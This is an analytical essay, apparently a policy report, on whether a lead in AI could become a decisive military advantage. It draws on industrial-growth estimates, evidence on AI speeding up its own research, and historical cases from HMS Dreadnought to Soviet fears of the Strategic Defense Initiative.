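Cutting costs threefold would do little for missile defence in orbit. At the Congressional Budget Office's prices, the defender would still spend almost 290 times as much as the attacker, or about 29 times as much if a first strike had destroyed nine in ten of the attacker's missiles. The same saving would matter more where the two sides' costs are already close, for example when cheap interceptors are used against drones.

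### If robots build the factories

In the fastest scenario, AI automates its own development until it can do nearly all intellectual work. It then directs robots that build more robots, factories and power stations, so the supply of human workers no longer limits production.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced human labour. The estimate uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It assumes AGI but no other new technology.

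| Assumption about the automated economy | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| It reinvests as much as possible | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| It reinvests only half its output | 20 months |
| It replaces fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power | Closer to two years |

The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two. If some tasks still needed people, workers freed from other jobs could do them. With one task in 20 left to humans, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short.

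Once output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production, but the early advantage would be much smaller. Suppose two countries begin with equal industry and follow Binder's path for electricity, with one starting two years later. Four years after the leader starts, its output is twice the original level and the rival's is about 1.4 times, so the leader is about 40% ahead. After six years, the leader produces twice as much as the rival. If the rival had begun with twice as much industry, the leader would only then have caught up.

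China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so it could lead in manufacturing even if it starts behind in AI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. They also consider doubling times as short as a week, in a sequence that ends with atomically precise manufacturing. No factory comes close to that precision, so a weekly doubling is far more speculative than Binder's estimate.

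Robot production currently doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Shortages of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, but far below the tens of millions that Binder envisages within a few years of AGI. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

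A government would also have to choose between growth and weapons. Steel and electronics that go into missiles cannot go into new factories, so arming early would slow a country's growth, while waiting would give its rivals more time to recognize the threat.

The weak point in Binder's case is that it starts by assuming AGI. The calculation is good evidence that physical industry could grow very fast after AGI, but it is no evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Binder thinks current AI systems are not close to AGI, despite their rapid progress.

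### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps build its successors. If this makes progress much faster, AGI could arrive sooner and a small lead could grow. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, even within one company.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the working code, but humans still had to edit about 88% of changes. The article also reports that Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to greater investment and computing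 power.

At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google had released more models by then, so the situation may have changed, but the interview offered much less evidence than the October report. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also described AI agents helping researchers build models, but he told Big Technology, in *Far from RSI?*, that the industry was "pretty far from the end state".

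METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a clearer acceleration when Anthropic gave it unusually deep access. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's November results. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

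The two companies' figures differ less than the headlines do. Google DeepMind's index rose about 1.3 times as fast after April as before, which matches the bottom of METR's range. The larger disagreement is over the cause. If AI were responsible for 60% of Anthropic's gain, AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

OpenAI's results fall between these accounts. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. Its models' ability to predict text has also improved much faster in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and computing power and less to automation. It thinks AI could bring many advances in quick succession in this part of model-building as soon as 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve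 is an artefact of how it measured progress, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Other evidence gives reasons for caution. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but traced the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of AI system, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates that AI made them two or four times as productive, but warns against relying on those estimates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied.

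METR also ran a direct test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, whereas human volunteers had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. Those models are now out of date, and further gains were hard to find because volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster.

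Together, the results make a moderate acceleration of AI research likely, at least at Anthropic, but they do not show that AI can run the whole process without people. Even if AI research doubled in speed, missile factories and shipyards would keep working at their present pace until someone used the better AI to change them.

### How long a lead lasts

Wildeford and Delaney judged that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. Released models are an imperfect guide to the gap because companies keep stronger ones for internal use.

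A lead of several months could grow if the leader's research accelerated and its rival's did not. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and starts progressing twice as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the rival would need another 18 months to reach the point the leader had reached by then. If both sides had doubled their speed, the rival would be only three months behind.

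Computing power may determine whether a country can keep an AI lead, because automated research needs large numbers of chips. US controls on chip sales to China could therefore help the United States keep its lead, but they take time to work. Google CEO Sundar Pichai says the computing power Google has now reflects decisions he made in 2024. A rival that lost access to new chips would still have the ones it had already installed, and would have more reason to develop its own.

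Theft could close the gap much faster, since a spy who copied a model's files would gain years of research at once. thezvi reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, and that AI companies are fighting "fraudulent distillation", in which outsiders train a model on a better one's answers without permission. Distillation can copy only what a model's answers reveal, so it gives little access to models a company keeps to itself. Even a thief with the complete model would need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

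Stolen AI would not give a rival the leader's factories or trained crews. But a rival that can counter a weapon does not need to copy it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the US government's estimate that Golden Dome will take three years to build, and argues that this is more than enough time for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project.

Suppose the shield takes three years to build. If the rival notices the construction after one year and takes another year to add enough missiles, it finishes a year before the shield is ready, even if it never catches up in AI. Now suppose the leader could build the shield in one year, and the rival noticed after six months and still needed a year to add the missiles. The shield would be ready six months before the missiles, giving the leader a real but brief advantage. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also lasted only four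 years.

An AI lead of months is probably too short to field large hardware unless AI also cuts construction time to about a year. It may be long enough to field software that works with existing sensors and missiles, especially if the rival does not know it has fallen behind.

### Signs that the fast path is real

The earliest evidence should come from the AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of the companies' research spending goes on capital instead of labour, and whether human oversight keeps up. If a company halved its research staff, added no computing power and still progressed at the same rate, that would be strong evidence of automation. OpenAI wants governments to require all leading developers to report such indicators.

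In industry, the time it takes robot production to double would have to fall from three years towards one. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers, so a sudden shortage of machine tools and precision gears would be an earlier sign than falling prices. Later, electricity generation would have to start doubling within a few years.

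Analysts could test Pimpale's forecast against the prices of satellites and interceptors. They would need to compare orders of similar size, so that they did not mistake savings from mass production for savings from AI, and to include the cost of the AI.

Military programmes would give the most direct evidence of how quickly an AI lead becomes military power. If a complex new weapon went from approval to service in two years and then passed independent trials, that would be a strong sign that AI had sped up more than paperwork. A decision to buy the Navy's next attack submarine several years before the planned date of 2040 would be another strong sign. If AI research doubled in speed again by the end of 2028 and programmes like these were no faster, the case for gradual change would be much stronger.

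## How states have acted when they expected the balance to shift

Governments will have to respond to a rival's AI programme before anyone knows how much military power it will yield. States have faced similar decisions before. In 1906 Britain built a battleship that outclassed every older one. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, then watched China build its first in the early 1960s. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared American computers, accurate missiles and missile defences. Senior British and American officials proposed attacking a rival while it was still weak, but neither government attacked.

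### HMS *Dreadnought*

In 1905 Britain had the largest navy in the world, and Germany was building a battle fleet to challenge it. A typical battleship carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. In December 1906, after only 14 months' work, Britain finished HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns and was about three knots faster. Older battleships had little chance against ships of this type, and Britain had more of the older ships than any other country.

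A leading military power that makes its own weapons outdated gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Suppose the leader has 40 old battleships, its rival has 20, and each new ship is worth three old ones. If both sides build ten new ships, the leader's strength is 70 and the rival's is 50, so the leader's advantage falls from 2:1 to 1.4:1. To keep the original ratio, the leader would have to build 20 new ships while the rival built ten. The United States could face the same problem if AI devalued aircraft carriers, since it has far more of them than China.

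Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, accepted this loss because he expected other navies to build such ships anyway. The US Congress had already approved two, and Japan had begun one. Waiting would not have protected the old fleet for long, and building first gave Britain a lead of almost three years over Germany, whose first comparable ship entered service in October 1909.

Fisher also suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning. The king reportedly told him he must be mad, and the government never took up the idea. Instead, both countries raced to build more ships. In 1908 Germany decided to start four large ships a year. The next year British ministers wrongly feared that it was secretly building even faster, and Britain ordered eight. Talks on a limit failed in 1912, largely because Germany wanted Britain to promise to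 stay neutral in a European war.

By August 1914 Britain had 29 ships of the new type and Germany had 17. Britain had kept its lead by spending more. That lead let its fleet keep Germany's in port for most of the First World War and blockade German trade. But it did not prevent the war or win it quickly, and the threat from mines and submarines, which were far cheaper than battleships, kept the British fleet away from the German coast.

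### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb gave the United States a weapon that no rival could match, but this advantage lasted only four years. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely.

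The United States first proposed an agreement. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear work in every country. No state would be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. The negotiations failed. Under each proposal, the other side would have had to accept a period of weakness in return for a promise, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's bargaining model.

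Some American officers wanted to be able to strike first. The clearest example in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) is a 1947 report by a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini. The board argued that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with those paragraphs marked. They did not argue against this change of policy, but told him it was a political decision for him to make.

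Truman never adopted preventive war as policy, and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950 his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. Both men made their case publicly only after the Soviet Union had ended the American nuclear monopoly by testing its own bomb. Gentile thinks preventive war never became policy partly because Americans believed in not striking first, and partly because nobody could say what would justify an attack.

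In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should be prepared to go to war if it refused. He thought the Soviets would probably give way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though his proposal was conditional on Soviet refusal. He later denied having supported preventive war, but admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been willing to threaten it.

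Russell's plan relied on the atomic monopoly to give the United States great leverage, but the monopoly gave much less than he hoped. Stalin feared that any concession would invite more pressure, so he became more stubborn. At a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, the Americans hoped for compromise, but the Soviets showed what Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but Holloway notes that they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

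The United States also had few bombs to threaten anyone with. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures it released decades later. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but feared that the bombing might make the population more willing to fight. The Soviet army could meanwhile overrun much of Western Europe. The American war plan at the end of that year assumed that a third world war would end with land campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

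The atomic bomb strengthened the American position. Holloway thinks it made Stalin more cautious and gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe. But it did not allow Truman to dictate the peace settlement. After the American monopoly ended, he approved work on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952. Three years later, the Soviet Union showed that it could build one too.

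Like the United States under Truman, the first state with an AI-designed wonder weapon could have too few of them to win a war and face a rival that refuses to be intimidated. The comparison is weaker for software weapons, which a state can copy in hours.

### China's first bomb

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, yet President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so badly as to be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses newly declassified documents to reconstruct the responses his government considered. One official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple.

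In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the defense secretary a study of ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. The options included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese forces from Taiwan, conventional air strikes on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering letter, called the use of overt force "unrealistic". China might retaliate or break any promise made under threat, and other countries would see little justification for an attack.

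Some officials looked for a way to hide responsibility. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) found the phrase "accidental drop" in a diary entry about a June 1963 White House meeting by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. The government's published record omits the passage.

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China, would join in or at least approve. In May 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, showed no interest. In September 1964 he told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower.

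Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not alter the balance of power in East Asia. A State Department study of October 1963, cited by the National Security Archive, described the bomb's "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises Johnson's later work on a strike. He thought that destroying China's nuclear plants would make India less likely to build its own bomb, but that the United States could not be sure of hitting them all and China could rebuild.

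In April 1964, Rostow sent Johnson's paper to the White House with a covering note that described it as the "broad consensus" of a group that included CIA and Pentagon officials (Rostow 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*). These analysts gave the president a reason to wait that Kennedy had lacked when he talked about bombing.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead. They would consider attacking China's nuclear plants only if the United States and China were already fighting, though they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. Johnson was a few weeks from an election and did not want a war with China. In *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director McCone (1964) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk said over lunch that day that the exact date of the test did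 not matter to his policy, because he knew the test was inevitable.

China exploded its bomb on 16 October. Seven weeks earlier, American analysts had judged that it would not test before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts believed was behind schedule. They had assumed it would use plutonium and thought they had found the reactor making it at Baotou, but that site made nuclear fuel materials. A strike on Baotou would have missed the plant that enriched the bomb's uranium.

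The worst fears also proved wrong, as China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good, which seems right, though nobody can know what would have followed. American forecasts remained too alarming for some time. In 1965 the US Navy expected China to have missile submarines within a few years, and some Navy officials proposed sinking the first on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

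### Soviet fears in the 1980s

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal but was falling behind in electronics. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of its General Staff, warned that precise conventional weapons, linked to sensors and automated command systems, could soon rival the effects of nuclear weapons. He reportedly told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers, and that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution. The leadership removed him as chief in September 1984, for reasons historians still debate.

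Soviet leaders also worried about an American first strike. The United States was building more accurate missiles, and some of those it began deploying in Europe in 1983 could hit Soviet territory within minutes. A declassified American intelligence review from 1990 describes a KGB computer program that scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Soviet analysts wanted a score of at least 60, but by 1984 it had reportedly fallen to 45. Nobody could measure the balance that precisely, and AI could encourage the same false precision.

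One Soviet answer was Perimeter, which went into service in 1985 and is often called Dead Hand. If an attack destroyed the normal command network, Perimeter could launch special rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over Soviet territory. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, leaders switched it on.
2. It checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether contact with the General Staff had been lost.
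3. If both had happened, a small crew in a protected bunker gained the authority to launch the command rockets.

By this account the last decision remained with people. Soviet designers had also considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership reportedly rejected it.

Perimeter was stabilising in one way, because a leader sure of retaliation could wait to see whether an alarm was real. But the system could also have gone wrong in a crisis, and it could not deter the United States while the Soviet Union kept it secret.

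The other great Soviet worry was missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces the Soviet response through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior official who advised the Communist Party on the defence industry. Soviet leaders thought SDI's aim was to weaken their retaliation after an American first strike.

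The Soviet Union first responded to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) by copying it. In July 1985 it approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and another for space-based weapons. Most of the projects were older ones that the defence industry had repackaged to win funding. Soviet scientists had already concluded that even prototypes of the laser and particle weapons at the centre of SDI were unlikely before about 2000, but the industry still asked to develop its own versions.

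By 1987 Soviet leaders preferred cheaper countermeasures. Engineers planned missiles that burned out sooner, spun to spread the heat of a laser, or released decoys. One design gave the largest Soviet missile eight second stages, so that a space-based defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Other planned weapons would have attacked the American satellites. The Soviet Union did not need to carry out most of these plans, because the United States never built the defence.

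Podvig argues that confidence in these countermeasures helped Soviet leaders to negotiate. In October 1986 they refused to cut long-range missiles unless Reagan limited SDI. The next year they dropped that demand and agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Podvig also finds no evidence that responding to SDI added much to the burden on the Soviet economy. This contradicts the popular account that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, though his documents cannot rule out a wider effect on Soviet morale.

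Ogarkov's warning about computers proved sounder than the fear of SDI. The 1991 Gulf War showed how much precise weapons and good sensors could do against an army that lacked them, although they failed against Iraq's mobile missiles. But Soviet nuclear forces still worked, so even a large lead in electronics did not give the United States a decisive advantage.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Attack | Race | Countermeasure | Agreement |
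|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*, 1906–14 | Fisher suggested it; Britain did not act | Yes, on both sides | Mines and submarines | Talks failed |
| US atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Some officers wanted one; Truman refused | Soviet crash programme | Stronger Soviet air defences and ground forces | Baruch Plan failed |
| China's bomb, 1961–64 | Kennedy's officials studied it; Johnson decided against it | China kept building | US limits on trade in advanced technology | Moscow refused to join in |
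| Soviet fears, 1983–87 | None | Brief attempt to match SDI | Harder-to-stop missiles; Perimeter | Missile treaty in 1987 |

None of the leading states gained a decisive advantage. Their rivals usually had years to respond. Germany took almost three years to put a comparable battleship into service, and the Soviet Union took four years to test an atomic bomb and about four to settle on its answer to SDI.

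Four cases are too few to estimate how often threatened states attack. Even if the chance of an attack were 50% in each case, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no attacks in all four. If it were 30%, the chance of seeing none would be 24%. These cases are also a selection, and other choices would suggest a much higher risk of attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Many historians think that fear of Russia's growing army made Germany more willing to go to war in 1914.

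Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. China had none in early 1964 either, but the United States expected it to fight back on a large scale and could not count on the Soviet Union to stay out. An open attack on American or Chinese AI projects therefore looks unlikely today, since both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians distrust such general lessons, which is frustrating for policymakers.

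AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could weaken restraint. Kennedy's officials wanted an attack that nobody could trace, but bombers and commandos were poorly suited to that. A cyberattack on a training run might look like an ordinary fault, which is one reason Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects. The damage would still not be permanent, because an AI company can repeat a failed training run, just as China could have rebuilt its plants.

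AI progress is also harder to observe. American satellites photographed the tower at China's test site, and analysts still misjudged the date of the test. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable the models inside it are. A government might also have less time to think. Robert Johnson began his studies in September 1962 and finished his analysis of a strike in April 1964. If an AI lead could become dangerous within months, a president might have to decide before anyone had completed a similar analysis.

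### China's build-up and its causes

China is adding nuclear weapons faster than any other state, but the build-up cannot be a response to the recent progress of large AI models. Independent researchers found the main fields of new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. CSIS estimates that China will have built about 350 new silos for long-range missiles by the 2030s. Fear of better American sensors may have contributed to the build-up.

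Chinese officials give other reasons. In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government accused the United States of undermining strategic stability by adding to its nuclear, space, cyber and missile defence forces. It discussed AI separately, as a technology changing war in general, and forecast that "intelligent" warfare was coming. China also says it will never use nuclear weapons first, which makes it more important that some of its nuclear forces could survive an attack.

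Chinese strategists have expressed growing concern about non-nuclear American weapons that could reach their missiles, according to CSIS. Silos are a strange response to that concern, because an enemy can easily find them. CSIS calculates that none of China's current silo missiles would survive an American nuclear strike, and that only two or three would survive in 2035 even if China had fully loaded its silos. China would also struggle to launch the missiles before an attack arrived, because it has just three early-warning satellites.

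China's silos increase the number of warheads an attacker would need. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need 686 warheads, nearly a fifth of its stockpile, to hit all 343 silo launchers that Kristensen and Korda counted. Some experts think China wants great-power status, or even superiority, more than safety. The evidence fits several motives, none of which depends on AI.

If Chinese leaders came to fear AI, changing the forces that rely on hiding would be more useful than building silos. They could keep more mobile launchers out of garrison, build better decoys, make their submarines quieter or move towards launching on warning. China could make several of these changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so only their timing or an official explanation would link them to it.

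### Russian and American policy

Russia's nuclear policy also looks more like a response to missile defence than to AI. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union, fearing the American Strategic Defense Initiative, developed a glider that could carry a warhead through the upper atmosphere and around missile defences. Podvig records that it flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as an answer to newer American defences. Avangard, the glide vehicle that Russia put into service in 2019, came out of the same work.

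Under Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024, reliable warning of a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones could justify a nuclear response. Cheap drones may therefore affect Russian nuclear policy before superintelligence does. In 2017 President Putin told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and that no one should monopolise it. That remark is hard to connect to any particular change in Russian nuclear forces.

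American leaders speak openly about a race in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan is mostly about industry, energy, exports and adoption, and does not propose using AI to overturn nuclear deterrence. But a Chinese official could reasonably read the call for dominance as a threat, and would find it hard to verify American assurances that it is not one.

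President Trump's order for the Golden Dome missile defense system cited the missiles of rival states, not AI. China and Russia called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. The Soviet Union responded in much the same way to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the cheapest countermeasures to Golden Dome are likely to resemble those available then.

| Action | Main cause | What AI contributes |
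|---|---|---|
| China's new silos | American nuclear and precision weapons, missile defence, perhaps status | No clear role |
| Russia's Avangard | American missile defence since the 1980s | None in its origins |
| Golden Dome | Other states' missiles | Its director expects AI to lower the cost |
| NSA's push for new encryption in December 2026 | Newly found weaknesses and progress in quantum computing | AI companies reported the weaknesses |
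| New software in nuclear command systems | Desire for faster decisions | AI is the tool itself |

The encryption order is the best example so far of a government changing its military systems because of an AI discovery. This countermeasure is fairly safe because replacing American codes does not threaten China's or Russia's missiles.

### Promises of human control

Governments have made their clearest joint commitment on the narrower question of who controls the use of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The statement is not a treaty, does not provide for inspections and does not cover Russia.

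It also covers only the final decision. AI could still detect the supposed attack, estimate how many missiles were coming and suggest replies before a president chose one. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US went further and promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. That wording covers some of the work before the decision, but leaves officials to judge which actions are critical.

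Militaries have practical reasons to test the limits of these promises. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in its journal in September 2026 that the United States, China and Russia were racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. The Pentagon calls the benefit "decision advantage". Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options drawn up by software and miss a better one that isn't on the list.

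He considers the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. The nuclear states have not held sustained talks about how each applies it. He would add a formal commitment by all the major nuclear powers and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The second proposal would do more to reduce the danger of a false alarm, but states that doubt their missiles would survive an attack would find it harder to accept.

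The prospect of superintelligence has so far had little visible effect on nuclear policy. Leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, and a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome that month urged governments to act. The US Navy hopes superintelligence will help design an attack submarine for the 2040s, which suggests it does not expect submarines to become easy to detect within a few years.
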